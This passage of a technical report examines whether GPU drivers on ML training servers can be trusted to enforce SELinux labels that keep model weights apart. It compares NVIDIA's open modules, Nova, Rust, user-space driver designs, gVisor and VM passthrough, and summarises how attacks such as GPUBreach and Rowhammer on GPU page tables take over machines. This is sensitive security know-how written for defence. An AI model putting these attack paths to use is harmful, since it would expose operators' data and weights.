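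Other changes would make the GPU harder to take over in the first place. The driver could keep page tables far from programs' data, so that no program could hammer the rows beside them. It could also put page tables in unpredictable places. Either change would help against all three attacks. However, Hu and colleagues warn that rows with distant addresses can be physical neighbors, so the driver's developers would need to know the memory chip's physical layout. Future GPUs could detect altered page table entries with a cryptographic check, or use memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes its neighbors in time, but an operator cannot add either feature to a card already in a server.

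NVIDIA's known response has mostly concerned the memory. Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to the company on November 11, 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. NVIDIA had already indicated in that notice that GPUs from four generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, might be susceptible. Google paid the team a $600 bounty. NVIDIA issued another notice on August 21, 2026, four days before the Toronto group published GPUThor.

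Lin and colleagues report no change to the driver's handling of GPU messages, and it is unclear whether NVIDIA's later updates added the missing checks. The code for GPUBreach is public, and the Toronto group planned to release the code for GPUThor on November 15, 2026, so an operator with GDDR6 cards should assume that attackers have both. Until NVIDIA confirms a fix, the safest course is to run only jobs with the same label on each server with such a card, and to keep the server's IOMMU in translating mode.

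## What changes when the driver's source is published?

Anyone can read the source code of NVIDIA's kernel modules for current GPUs, and operators can repair the modules themselves. This removes one obstacle to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that a reference monitor be small enough to verify, because people outside NVIDIA can't verify code they can't read. But the modules are still about a million lines long, and the firmware that took over much of their work is closed.

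### From closed modules to published source

NVIDIA first published source code for its Linux kernel modules in May 2022, with driver series 515, under licenses that let anyone modify and redistribute it. That version targeted data center GPUs, and support for desktop and workstation cards was still in alpha. Two years later, with series 560, NVIDIA made the open modules the default in its installers.

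| GPU generation | Example | Which modules work |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | V100 | Proprietary only |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | A100, H100 | Either; NVIDIA recommends the open ones |
| Grace Hopper, Blackwell and later | B200 | Open only |

The newest training nodes load no proprietary NVIDIA kernel module. A server with both old and new cards still needs the proprietary version, because the open and proprietary versions can't run side by side. An administrator can check which one is loaded with `modinfo nvidia`, which gives the license as "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open module and "NVIDIA" for the proprietary one.

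The oldest GPUs in the table can't use the open modules because they have no GSP. NVIDIA has therefore published driver source only for GPUs on which closed firmware can do much of the work the driver used to do.

Publishing the driver's source let more people read it but did not in itself make the code safer. According to NVIDIA, the open and proprietary versions come from the same source code, so a flaw found in the open modules may well exist in the proprietary ones. An A100 node running the older proprietary version therefore gets no protection from its closed source.

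### What an operator can do with the source

NVIDIA's installer includes precompiled open kernel modules, and an operator who uses them has to trust that they match the published source. The operator can instead install everything except the kernel modules and compile those from the published source. This protects against an attacker who has broken into NVIDIA's build machines, but not one who has changed the source. An operator who also signs the compiled modules with a key kept off the training nodes can make those nodes refuse any other NVIDIA module.

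An operator can also change the code. For example, a modified nvidia.ko could record the SELinux label of the process that creates each client and refuse to duplicate objects between clients whose labels differ. This would stop a Trojan horse from sharing a GPU buffer with a job that has a different label. Processes in a single training job could still share buffers because they have the same label. An operator could also add range checks to the numbers that the driver reads from the GPU, since GPUBreach exploited those numbers.

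These patches would be small, but somebody would have to port them to every new release. NVIDIA publishes the source one whole release at a time, so a reviewer can compare two releases line by line but has to work out the reason for each change. The VAX team reviewed each change before it went into the kernel.

gVisor's engineers read the published source to learn which requests a sandbox should allow. Quarkslab and the GPUBreach team used it to find flaws and build working attacks.

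Keeping the source closed would have slowed this work but probably not stopped it. LevelBlue located security fixes by comparing compiled drivers, and AI tools are making reverse engineering easier. On balance, publication helps operators who install fixes quickly, but it may hurt those who don't, because the source helps attackers turn a published fix into an attack on unpatched machines.

### The firmware that stays closed

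Phoronix reported that the GSP firmware NVIDIA added to Linux's shared firmware collection for three GPU generations took up 62 MB. AMD's firmware for more than a decade of GPUs took up 80 MB. NVIDIA's 2022 firmware contains 9.7 MB of resource manager code. The GSP is a RISC-V processor, whose instructions are usually two or four bytes long, so that code contains at least 2.4 million instructions, compared with the 100,000 that Anderson doubted anyone could validate.

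Other closed programs run before the GSP's main firmware. The patch set *gpu: nova-core: add Turing support* (Tabi, 2026) shows part of the sequence on Turing cards. The driver loads a small boot program from disk and uses it to start another program, which comes from the card's BIOS. Even NVIDIA's published source tree contains boot loaders in binary form, so an evaluator can't assume all of it is readable.

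Because much of the resource manager now runs outside the kernel, an operator could in principle leave the firmware out of the trusted computing base for the host's files. This would require an IOMMU in translating mode and a driver that checked every message from the GPU. NVIDIA's driver did not check every message when researchers attacked it with GPUBreach.

The operator has no such defense for data on the GPU, because nothing outside the GPU can check what the firmware does. Even if each GPU runs jobs with only one label at a time, the operator still relies on the firmware to reset the GPU properly between jobs.

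Researchers can disassemble the firmware, but each new driver version brings new firmware to study. A capable operator could patch a flaw in the kernel module the day it is found, but has to wait for NVIDIA to fix a flaw in the firmware, because the GPU accepts only firmware with NVIDIA's signature.

### Nova, a new driver inside Linux

Nova is a new driver for NVIDIA GPUs that developers are writing in Rust within the Linux kernel project. It is meant to succeed Nouveau on every GPU with a GSP. Engineers at NVIDIA and Red Hat develop and maintain it, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*.

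Nova has two parts. Nova-Core starts the GSP and exchanges commands with it. Nova-DRM builds on Nova-Core and gives programs access to the GPU through Linux's own graphics subsystem. The split lets other drivers use Nova-Core without Nova-DRM, including one that will provide GPUs to virtual machines.

Nova can be much simpler than Nouveau because the GSP firmware now handles most of the hardware details that Nouveau's developers had to reverse engineer. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* acknowledges that this moves much of the complexity into the firmware. Nova would therefore considerably shrink the kernel's part of the trusted computing base, but not the firmware's part.

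Nova's development is also easier for a reviewer to follow. Its developers post changes in public, usually with an explanation and the names of the people who reviewed them. In March 2026, Danilo Krummrich (2026), a maintainer of Linux's Rust graphics code, submitted the changes to that code for Linux 7.1, which added 7,125 lines and removed 3,058. A small team could read that much in one nine- or ten-week release cycle.

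Nova cannot train a model yet. *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) reports that Linux 7.4 was in its fifth test release at the end of November 2026. The Linux kernel change log (2026) shows that Nova gained basic parts in this version: a memory allocator, code for GPU page tables, and interrupt handling. Programs can now query Nova for the GPU's name and the amount of usable memory, but the log lists no way for them to submit work. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that support for virtual GPUs will start to arrive in Linux 7.5.

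The build option for Nova-Core is off by default, and its description in the Linux kernel's *drivers/gpu/nova-core/Kconfig* contains a warning that the driver "is work in progress and may not be functional." Support for training GPUs has also come late. In early 2026, an NVIDIA engineer wrote in a message archived by the Linux news site LWN that the A100's chip needed more code, that Hopper was untested, and that work on Blackwell's data center GPUs had not begun. The developers have since fixed problems with Hopper and Blackwell, but a training node will need NVIDIA's own modules for some time.

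Nova also depends on particular firmware versions. In March 2026, its source contained definitions for the firmware of driver 570.144. NVIDIA's own driver has since reached series 620. If NVIDIA fixes a firmware flaw only in a newer series, Nova's users won't get the fix until its developers adapt the driver.

### What Rust's checks catch

NVIDIA's kernel modules are written in C, which lets a programmer use memory after freeing it or write past the end of an array. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could use freed memory. It gives every value one owner, frees the value when that owner goes out of scope, and rejects code in which a reference could outlast its value. It also rejects code in which two threads could change the same data without coordination. Rust checks array indexes while the program runs, because they are often unknown before that.

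These rules would have caught some of the flaws in NVIDIA's driver. In ordinary Rust, a function that may find no GPU must return a type that makes the caller handle that case, which would have exposed the missing check behind the first flaw Quarkslab reported. GPUBreach exploited an unchecked number, which an index check would have rejected before the driver could write to other kernel memory.

A failed check can still cause trouble, because in the Linux kernel it stops the running thread immediately, without the usual cleanup. Quarkslab's attack used such a stop to leave a dangling link in the driver's data. A safe driver therefore has to test untrusted numbers itself and return an error if they are wrong. Nova's developers partly did this when they changed the code that reads firmware files so that it detects arithmetic overflow.

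Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protection. A driver has to access hardware and call kernel functions written in C, and the compiler can't check either. Programmers put this code in blocks marked "unsafe", then wrap the blocks in functions that the rest of the driver can use safely, provided the wrappers are correct. In July 2026, developers found that the wrapper for GPU address spaces let drivers share data between threads even when the data was not safe to share, a flaw described in the log as "unsound". Another patch that month corrected the safety instructions for a function that takes a raw pointer, because they described the wrong kind of object. The compiler couldn't have caught that mistake because the instructions are in a comment.

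Most logic errors also get past the compiler. Nova's code for exchanging messages with the GSP moved a queue position incorrectly and used wrong indexes. Developers fixed these errors for Linux 7.1. For 7.4, they corrected memory barriers, instructions that control the order in which the GPU and the processor see each other's writes.

Rust helps least with the page tables, which matter most for labels. The compiler treats a page table entry as a number, so if Nova wrote the address of job A's page into job B's table, the code would still be valid Rust and job B could read job A's weights. The compiler also can't check which program should have access to a buffer, so it would not have caught the permission flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in December 2026. A Rust driver would remove many of the ways to tamper with SELinux's tables, but someone would still have to check by other means that the driver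 keeps jobs apart.

### AMD's open driver

AMD's driver has been open for longer than NVIDIA's. AMD develops it inside the Linux kernel project, where outsiders can follow each change, and publishes much of the software that programs use to run computations on its GPUs. The firmware is closed, as it is with NVIDIA.

The driver's huge collection of register definitions keeps growing. *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC1 is Officially Released* (sk, 2026) lists AMD header files among the new version's main features.

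AMD's developers are still fixing basic memory errors. The changes for Linux 7.3 and 7.4 add many missing bounds checks, including one that rejects video messages with dimensions above 4,096, and fix a case where the driver could use data for too long. The fixes are a good sign that people read the code, but they also show that years of public development have not removed the kinds of errors that Rust's rules would mostly prevent.

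### Could AI make a safer driver cheap?

Rewriting a million-line driver in Rust used to be too expensive to consider. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the AI model Claude as it ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days. NVIDIA's open modules are about twice as long, so at the same speed a port would take less than a month. This is only an inference from a very different program. An AI agent can test each change to Bun immediately on an ordinary computer, but a driver needs tests on every supported GPU, and a mistake can freeze the machine.

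The nvdriver project provides more direct evidence. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes it as a replacement for nvidia.ko, written mostly in Rust with AI-assisted reverse engineering. The driver runs NVIDIA's existing CUDA libraries. Version 0.2, from December 1, 2026, moved more memory management from C to Rust.

Testing of the driver has lagged behind its development. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* found that the developers had verified the first version on real hardware only with the V100, a GPU from 2017. For other generations, they had compared the Rust code with NVIDIA's machine code in an emulator. When volunteers tried the driver on real cards, the firmware never started on two, and reads between GPUs froze a machine with RTX 3090s. By default, the driver also ran the V100's memory faster than its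 rated speed, and one user's card then hung or produced invalid numbers.

Nobody should run nvdriver on a node that protects valuable weights. But it suggests that AI has made writing a driver much less work, so that most of the remaining work is testing. NVIDIA is best placed to do the testing because it has every GPU model and the hardware documentation.

A faithful port would reproduce the original's logic, so it would lack any permission checks the original lacked. If it translated C pointers literally, much of the new code would be in unsafe blocks. An operator would gain more from a rewrite that left out the display code and supported only one GPU generation, because there would be less code to review.

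| Driver | Kernel code | How outsiders see changes | Usable for training in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA open modules | C, about 1.1 million lines | One release at a time | Yes |
| Nova | Mostly Rust | One change at a time | No |
| nvdriver | Mostly Rust | One change at a time | Experimentally, on the V100 |
| AMD | C, over 5 million lines | One change at a time | Yes, on AMD GPUs |

All four depend on closed firmware, at least on current GPUs.

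### Can anyone evaluate the kernel now?

The Orange Book required evaluators to analyze source code but did not require vendors to publish it, so a vendor could show the code to the evaluators in confidence. NVIDIA could do the same with the GSP firmware for a government or a large customer, and this would add more to an evaluation than another public review of the kernel modules.

At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,700 hours, or a little over three years of work, to read the published modules of version 555.58.02. A company that spends billions of dollars on GPUs could afford to assign twenty reviewers and finish in two months. The reviewers would find flaws, but they could not show that none remained.

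They would also have to keep up with changes to the kernel as well as the driver. Linux 7.4 began with 19,000 changes, or about 300 for each day of the release cycle. The graphics driver update for 7.3 contained 2,074. An operator can use an older kernel that receives only fixes, but has to move to a new version of the NVIDIA driver whenever a serious flaw appears.

A proof of correctness would cover all possible inputs, and AI may make proofs easier to write, as it has made rewriting code easier. But a proof about the driver requires an exact description of what the GPU and its firmware do in response to each command. Without that description, a proof could show that the driver's own code never corrupts kernel memory, but not that two jobs' weights stay separate on the GPU. Even the more limited proof would not be enough to protect the labels, because millions of lines of other C code run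 with the same privileges in the same kernel.

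## Can the driver run outside the kernel?

Most of a GPU driver can run outside the kernel. Researchers have built such drivers for small GPUs from AMD, Intel and Arm, usually with little loss of speed. A flaw in one doesn't directly expose SELinux's tables, because the flawed code runs as an ordinary program. But nobody has moved a training GPU's driver out of the kernel, and a driver that serves jobs with different labels could still pass data between them.

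### Separating isolation from management

Part of a GPU driver isolates programs from each other by controlling which memory each can reach. The rest manages the device by placing buffers, queuing commands and signaling when work has finished. The isolation code needs the kernel's protection because programs that don't trust each other depend on it. The management code doesn't need to be trusted nearly as much. If each program has its own copy and one copy misplaces a buffer within its program's memory, the error affects only that program.

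The safest designs therefore keep the isolating code in the kernel and move out as much of the rest as they can. Moving everything out can make a system less safe. The small machine learning framework tinygrad has a driver for recent AMD desktop cards that runs inside the user's program, with AMD's kernel module unloaded. The project's *AM Driver* lists a system without an IOMMU as an optional requirement, partly for peer-to-peer transfers. On such a system, a program that controls the card can make it overwrite any host memory, including the label table. That access may be acceptable on one person's workstation, but it would defeat the labels on a shared server.

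### Glider

Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach (2014), in *Glider*, split the Linux drivers for two GPUs, AMD's Radeon HD 6450 and the graphics processor in Intel's Ivy Bridge chips. They kept the code that enforces isolation in the kernel, calling it the device kernel, and turned most of the management code into a library that each application loads into its own memory.

The device kernel gives the whole GPU to one application at a time. On the Radeon, a turn goes like this:

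1. The device kernel loads an IOMMU table that contains only the application's own host memory, and sets the range of GPU memory that the application may use.
2. The application's library writes commands to a queue in its own memory. To start them, it asks the device kernel to write to a GPU register, and the device kernel checks that the register is on a list of permitted ones.
3. When the turn ends, the device kernel refuses further commands, waits for the GPU to finish, saves the registers and flushes the GPU's caches.

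Because Glider swaps the IOMMU table at every turn, the IOMMU can keep one job's GPU code out of another job's host memory.

The design needs three things from the hardware. An IOMMU, page tables or a similar mechanism must limit the memory that the GPU can reach for each application. An application must not be able to change those limits through the registers and commands it needs for its own work. The kernel must also be able to tell which application an interrupt belongs to, which is easy when only one application has the GPU. If the hardware doesn't meet all three requirements, more of the driver has to stay in the kernel.

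On both GPUs, the display code stayed in the device kernel and made up about half of that kernel. Changing a screen's resolution involves setting voltages and clocks on the card, and the team did not want to risk untrusted code damaging it.

| | Radeon HD 6450 | Intel Ivy Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted driver code, before and after | 55,000 and 36,000 lines | 39,000 and 24,000 lines |
| Reduction in trusted code | 35% | 38% |
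| Calls that the trusted code accepts, before and after | 56 and 9 | 68 and 7 |
| Delay when an application loads the library | 109 ms | 66 ms |
| Speed in benchmarks | Equal to the original driver or better | Not measured |

A training node does not need the display code. If the original Radeon driver contained as much display code as Glider does, removing it from both would leave 36,000 lines before the split and 17,000 after, a reduction of 53 percent.

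On the Radeon, Glider multiplied large matrices about as fast as the original driver and small ones faster, because a program can call its own library without entering the kernel. Switching the GPU from one application to another took 42 microseconds on average. The main drawback was higher processor use, which rose from 54 to 75 percent in one graphics test and from 42 to 72 percent in another because the library keeps checking whether the GPU has finished.

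The device kernel may be slightly too permissive with Radeon commands. AMD's driver rejected commands that wrote to certain high-numbered registers. Amiri Sani and colleagues found no such registers in AMD's documentation, decided that the check had nothing to do with security, and left it out. They were probably right, but an outsider can't be sure what an undocumented register does.

The Glider paper lists harder sharing as a drawback, because two applications have no common driver to pass a buffer between them, so their libraries have to communicate directly. On a labeled system this would be an advantage, because SELinux can check communication between processes but not sharing inside a driver.

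### A driver in its own process

Metzger and colleagues moved Panfrost, a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, into a single process that all programs share. They ran it on Morello, an experimental Arm computer, under CheriBSD, a research version of FreeBSD.

Programs and their graphics library need no changes. A small added library intercepts each request for the driver and sends it to the driver process over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Programs map GPU buffers into their own memory, so bulk data does not go through the socket. When a program submits work, the driver process passes it to a scheduler in the kernel. The kernel later wakes the driver process to put the work in the GPU's queue.

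Interrupts were harder to move, because they need a fast response and waking a process takes time. The team split the handler in two. The first part is an eBPF program, a small program in a restricted language that the kernel runs in a sandbox. It acknowledges the interrupt, records the cause and leaves the rest to the driver process. The sandbox lets it access only the GPU's registers and return a number.

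If the GPU sent a false length to a driver running outside the kernel, as in GPUBreach, the driver would corrupt its own memory rather than the kernel's. A deliberate backdoor in the driver would also lose direct access to other processes' credentials.

### Why page tables have to stay trusted

These protections would do little if the driver process could write the GPU's page tables. An attacker who took over the driver could map any process's memory for the GPU, then run a GPU program to copy it. The attacker could also map SELinux's label table and have the GPU change it.

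Metzger and colleagues therefore put the page-table code in a separate kernel component of 822 lines, which the operating system's vendor would review. Only two of its functions create page-table entries. One maps a whole buffer in advance, and the other handles page faults. Both accept only memory that the kernel has set aside for GPU buffers. The driver process also cannot access the registers that set the location of the GPU's page tables. With that access, it could build false tables in an ordinary buffer and point the GPU to them.

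An IOMMU could block mappings of host memory but not of the card's own memory. NVIDIA's page tables are in the card's memory, so a trusted component would have to control every route to it. Early NVIDIA GPUs had several indirect routes. The component would probably also have to check the driver's messages to the GSP, because the GSP's firmware helps manage the card's memory.

In the Mali prototype, the kernel ended up with more GPU code than before. The original driver had 3,209 lines. The page-table component, the eBPF interpreter and a general framework for GPU drivers outside the kernel total 4,511. However, drivers for other GPUs could share the framework and the interpreter, and this code would be small compared with a driver of a million lines.

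Nobody knows how much of NVIDIA's driver would have to stay in the kernel, and the part that stayed could have flaws too. The first flaw Quarkslab found was in code that maps memory for the GPU, and some of that code would belong in the trusted component.

### Sharing an address space with CHERI

Metzger and colleagues built a second version to reduce the overhead of communicating with the driver. It relies on CHERI, a processor design in which every pointer carries bounds and permissions that the hardware checks at each use. Software can narrow these rights but never widen them. The processor marks a pointer invalid if a program tampers with it.

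With CHERI, the driver and the programs that use it can share one address space, since each can reach only the memory for which it holds valid pointers. A program can then pass the driver a pointer to its request instead of copying the request. Switching between the two also takes less processor time. In a small test, separate address spaces took 12 percent more processor cycles than a shared one, apparently because the Morello processor discards its branch predictions when it changes address space.

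Discarding them is meant to prevent attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether the program needs them. One process can sometimes steer another's speculation to leak data. Metzger and colleagues propose a new processor register that would confine speculation to one process's code. They could not add it to a finished chip, so they simulated its effect on performance. The speed reported for the CHERI version is therefore based on a protection that Morello lacks.

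CHERI processors are still rare, so a training cluster would have to use the version with separate address spaces for now. That version would control access to the GPU's registers less precisely, because an ordinary processor can expose them to a process only in whole pages.

### How much speed would a training job lose?

Both versions slowed programs down modestly on average, compared with Panfrost in the kernel:

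| Version | Compute: mean | Compute: range | Graphics: mean | Graphics: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate address space | 7.9% | 0.1% to 48.2% | 5.5% | −0.2% to 12.6% |
| Shared address space with CHERI | 6% | −0.2% to 36.6% | 5% | 0.01% to 11.2% |

The range is wide because programs use the driver to very different degrees. Suppose a program takes time T with the kernel driver and submits s pieces of work to the GPU, and the new design delays each submission by d. The slowdown is then roughly

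s × d / T.

If the delay d added to each submission were 20 microseconds, a program with 100 submissions per second would lose 0.2 percent of its time, and one with 10,000 would lose 20 percent. Two compute benchmarks with many short pieces of work slowed by more than 20 percent, while all the others slowed by less than 9 percent. A program can hide some of the delay by submitting new work while the GPU is still busy.

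A 7.9 percent overhead would add almost $14 million to the cost of a run that occupies 10,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour. The overhead for CUDA would probably be much lower, because CUDA programs submit work through the doorbell without involving the kernel, while on Morello every submission passed through the driver process and the kernel's scheduler. Gu and colleagues found that most data movement is also invisible to the kernel. Moving the kernel modules into a process need not change this fast path. It would mostly slow setup and memory allocation, which a training job does less often.

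This estimate is untested. Metzger and colleagues expect their approach to suit larger drivers, because they have the same main parts. But NVIDIA's modules are about 360 times as long as Panfrost, and the Mali GPU has no memory of its own. Neither Metzger's group nor Amiri Sani's tested a data center GPU or a job spread over several GPUs.

Neither team tested GPUDirect either, and it may be the hardest part to move. If NVIDIA's kernel modules became an untrusted process, the network card's driver could not rely on the GPU page addresses they supply, because a wrong address could make the card send another job's weights. The trusted component would have to supply the addresses and withdraw them when the job ends, which would make that component larger.

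### Windows and microkernels

Early versions of Windows NT ran graphics drivers outside the kernel, and a single system call could need up to six processor mode changes. Microsoft moved much of the graphics system into the kernel with version 4.0. Its *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* credits the move with better graphics performance and lower memory requirements. The driver model introduced with Windows Vista runs less driver code in the kernel, according to Microsoft's *Benefits of the WDDM*, but part of each graphics driver remains there.

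Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) predicts a large reduction in kernel code for networking, camera, USB, printer, storage and audio drivers over the coming years. Graphics drivers, however, "will continue to run in kernel mode for performance reasons." For drivers that stay in the kernel, Microsoft is adding compiler safeguards, isolation between drivers, and limits on DMA. Microsoft's *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026) mentions performance work on user-mode drivers for PCIe devices with DMA. GPUs are also PCIe devices with DMA, but the announcement does not name graphics drivers among those that will move to user mode.

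The performance argument for keeping the driver in the kernel is stronger for games, where buyers notice a slowdown of a few percent, than for training jobs that keep a GPU busy with long tasks. Few training nodes run Windows, but if Microsoft ever required GPU vendors to move their drivers out of the kernel, some of the vendors' work would probably carry over to Linux.

Microkernels, which keep only minimal code in the kernel, run all drivers as processes. Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia system, and the Genode framework have GPU drivers outside the kernel. Metzger and colleagues found no published comparison of these drivers' speed with that of kernel drivers.

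The seL4 microkernel is attractive for a labeled system because it has a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. Parker, who worked on its driver framework, explains that a driver's only special privilege in seL4 is access to its own device's control registers. If the device uses DMA, an IOMMU has to confine its transfers.

Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers* reports that an Ethernet driver in this framework has under 600 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has nearly 5,000. On one processor core, the shorter driver saturated a 1 gigabit per second link, while Linux reached about half that speed. The driver is short partly because a separate component, the virtualiser, handles sharing between clients. Someone could realistically prove a driver this short correct.

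The seL4 framework supports GPUs only for two-dimensional graphics, and CUDA would need far more than that. Even this limited support relies on a Linux driver running in a virtual machine. Nobody has written a GPU driver for the framework that is as short as the Ethernet one.

### Filtering requests with gVisor

gVisor leaves NVIDIA's driver in the kernel and restricts the requests that reach it. Each container runs on top of the sentry, a program that implements most Linux system calls itself. The sentry cannot imitate a GPU, so a component called nvproxy forwards CUDA's ioctls to the real driver. It copies each request, along with any data the request points to, into the sentry's memory and forwards only commands that gVisor's developers have implemented. nvproxy can therefore distinguish the control commands that all look alike to SELinux's ioctl filter.

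An attacker who takes over the sentry can bypass these checks, leaving only seccomp, a Linux filter for system calls. gVisor's *package nvproxy* shows that the seccomp rules depend on which driver features the operator has enabled, but they cannot distinguish the control commands either.

nvproxy also does not check the work that a job submits once the driver has mapped the doorbell. gVisor lists extra isolation between GPU jobs as a non-goal. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a service based on gVisor, warns that the sandbox does not mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities and advises against letting containers take turns on a GPU.

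Unlike the research drivers, gVisor already runs on training GPUs, including the A100, H100 and B200. It does not support RDMA natively, though, so for now it suits evaluations and other jobs that fit on one server.

nvproxy could do more for labels. Its designers considered having it track every driver object that a sandbox creates and reject handles to any others. If each job had its own sandbox, this would prevent a job from duplicating another job's buffer, with no change to NVIDIA's code.

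### A label for the driver process

SELinux can't confine code in the kernel, but it can confine a driver process like any other program. Suppose an operator had a driver like Metzger and colleagues' for a training GPU on Linux, and gave it an SELinux type of its own, gpu_driver_t. The policy could then have rules such as these:

- Only gpu_driver_t may open the device nodes that give access to the GPU's registers and interrupts.
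- Jobs may connect to the driver's socket and open the node for GPU buffers, but may not read the driver's memory.
- gpu_driver_t may not open weights files, use the network or load kernel modules.

An attacker who took over this driver could not read a checkpoint from disk or send it over the network, but a running job's weights are also in GPU buffers. In Metzger and colleagues' design, each program gives the driver its open descriptor for the GPU, and the kernel framework lets the driver map GPU buffers into its own memory. The attacker could probably use the descriptors and the mapping to read the buffers of every job the driver serves.

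Levels can limit the damage from a compromised driver. A job sends requests to the driver and receives replies, so information flows both ways, and the two inequalities allow this only when the labels are equal. A driver labeled (3, {A}) can therefore serve only jobs labeled (3, {A}). The operator could run one driver process for each label, each with its own GPU. If an attacker then took over the (3, {A}) driver, SELinux would prevent the driver from writing A's data to any file or socket with a lower label.

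To give a GPU to a job with another label, the operator would end the driver process, clear and reset the GPU, and start a new driver process with the new label. Ending the process also discards everything in the driver's own memory, whereas a kernel driver may keep data from one job to the next. The trusted computing base would still include the page-table component and the firmware. The prototype supports only one driver process per GPU, so running two labels on one GPU at the same time would require extending the design.

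A single driver process for all labels would be simpler to run but would have to be a trusted subject, exempt from the write rule. It would read requests from jobs at s3 and send replies to jobs at s0. SELinux could not check whether a reply contained s3 data, because it doesn't track data inside a process's memory. Amiri Sani and colleagues raise the same objection to shared drivers outside the kernel, noting that an attacker who takes over the shared process can attack every application that uses it.

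| Where the management code runs | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|
| In the kernel, with or without gVisor's filter | Everything on the machine, including the labels |
| In one process for all labels | GPU data of every job |
| In one process per label, each with its own GPU | GPU data of jobs with that label |
| In a library inside each job, as in Glider | Only what the job could already reach |

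Glider fits a labeled system best because its library runs with the job's own label, so no shared driver process needs an exemption. Jobs have to take turns on the GPU. That would close the covert channels between jobs running side by side, but each switch would still have to clear local memory and registers.

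## Do virtual machines and confidential computing help?

A virtual machine lets an operator move the whole GPU driver out of the host's kernel without splitting or rewriting it. The driver runs in the kernel of the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine, and the host still enforces the labels that separate guests. For GPUs used for training, this is probably the most effective protection an operator can set up for labels today. Confidential computing also protects the guest from the host, but the driver stays inside the guest, where a flaw in it can still defeat any labels that the guest's kernel enforces.

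### One guest, one label

In GPU passthrough, the host assigns a physical card to a guest by binding the card to vfio-pci, a general Linux driver that contains no code for running a GPU. The guest then loads NVIDIA's driver as it would on an ordinary server.

OpenStack's *Enable VFIO devices with kernel variant drivers*, a design document for cloud management software, describes a default setting that detaches a device from the host before giving it to a guest and reattaches it after the guest is gone. Reattaching an NVIDIA card could load NVIDIA's driver into the host's kernel, so a labeled host should not have that driver installed.

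Linux runs each virtual machine as a process, usually QEMU, so SELinux can label it like any other process. To use a GPU, QEMU opens a node under /dev/vfio that belongs to that card or to a small group of devices that includes it. The operator can label one GPU's node (3, {A}) and another's (3, {B}), and the ordinary rules then keep each guest to its own card. QEMU may also need a node that all guests share, but the code behind it is a small part of Linux, not a vendor's driver.

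If a Trojan horse in the (3, {A}) guest exploits a flaw like those Quarkslab found and takes over the guest's kernel, it can change every label the guest keeps. But the guest's own label is in the host's memory, so QEMU can still write only to disk images and network connections that A's label allows.

Digital's VAX security kernel had nearly the same design, but it performed every device transfer itself, while a host with GPU passthrough depends on the IOMMU to confine the transfers.

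All of this assumes that every job in a guest has the same label. If an operator runs jobs labeled (3, {A}) and (3, {B}) in one guest, their separation depends on the vendor's driver again.

### What the host still has to trust

The host's trusted computing base still includes the hypervisor, the software that runs the guests. On Linux, part of the hypervisor is in the kernel and part is in QEMU. An attacker who breaks out of the guest into QEMU controls a process with the guest's label, so SELinux can still confine that process. A flaw in the kernel part would expose the labels.

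The IOMMU has to limit the GPU to its guest's memory. If it does, an attack like GPUBreach would give the attacker root in the guest, because the buffers it abuses belong to the guest's driver. Linux groups devices that can reach each other without going through the IOMMU, and doesn't split a group between guests. On a server with ACS turned off, a GPU and a network card may be in the same group.

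The GPU's firmware matters more than before because a hostile guest controls the driver that loads it. The guest can't load firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but it might load an old signed release with a known flaw if the card accepts one. It might also try to change the card's flash memory, which keeps its contents through a reset, so the change could affect the next guest.

The host has no NVIDIA driver, so it can't run NVIDIA's memory scrubber and relies on the card's own reset to clear the card between guests. An operator who doubts that the reset clears everything could start a small trusted guest between tenants only to overwrite the GPU's main memory, local memory and registers.

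### What passthrough costs

Passthrough should slow a job only slightly when the job stays on its own GPU, because the guest writes to the doorbell directly and the hypervisor isn't involved in submitting work. The host has to keep the guest's memory in place for DMA, so it can't assign the same memory to several guests.

Traffic between devices is a bigger problem. Virtual machines need ACS, according to NVIDIA's NCCL documentation, so an operator can't turn it off to keep this traffic from going through the processor. For full speed, NVIDIA recommends letting network cards store address translations. A malicious device can use this PCIe feature to get past the IOMMU, so the operator has to accept either slower transfers or a network card whose firmware can bypass the host's protection.

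GPUDirect RDMA also requires the network card to be assigned to the guest. The host then no longer handles the guest's packets, so it can't apply labels to them, and the network's switches have to keep guests with different labels apart.

Each label needs its own guest and its own GPUs, which wastes capacity if many small jobs have different labels. Switching labels wastes little by comparison. If stopping one guest, resetting the cards and starting another takes ten minutes, a server with eight GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour loses less than $3 of computing time.

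### Virtual GPUs put vendor code back in the host

NVIDIA's vGPU software divides one card among several guests, which avoids some of that waste. According to *vfio/nvidia-vgpu* (Wang, 2025), a document proposed for the Linux kernel, each guest runs its own driver, and a Virtual GPU Manager on the host creates the virtual GPUs and controls the physical one. When the manager creates a virtual GPU, it assigns it a fixed amount of the card's memory, which no other guest can use until the manager destroys that virtual GPU.

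The fixed allocation closes the simple covert channel through free GPU memory. But the manager is part of the trusted computing base for every label on the machine, and guests send it requests. On Linux, it also depends on NVIDIA modules in the host's kernel.

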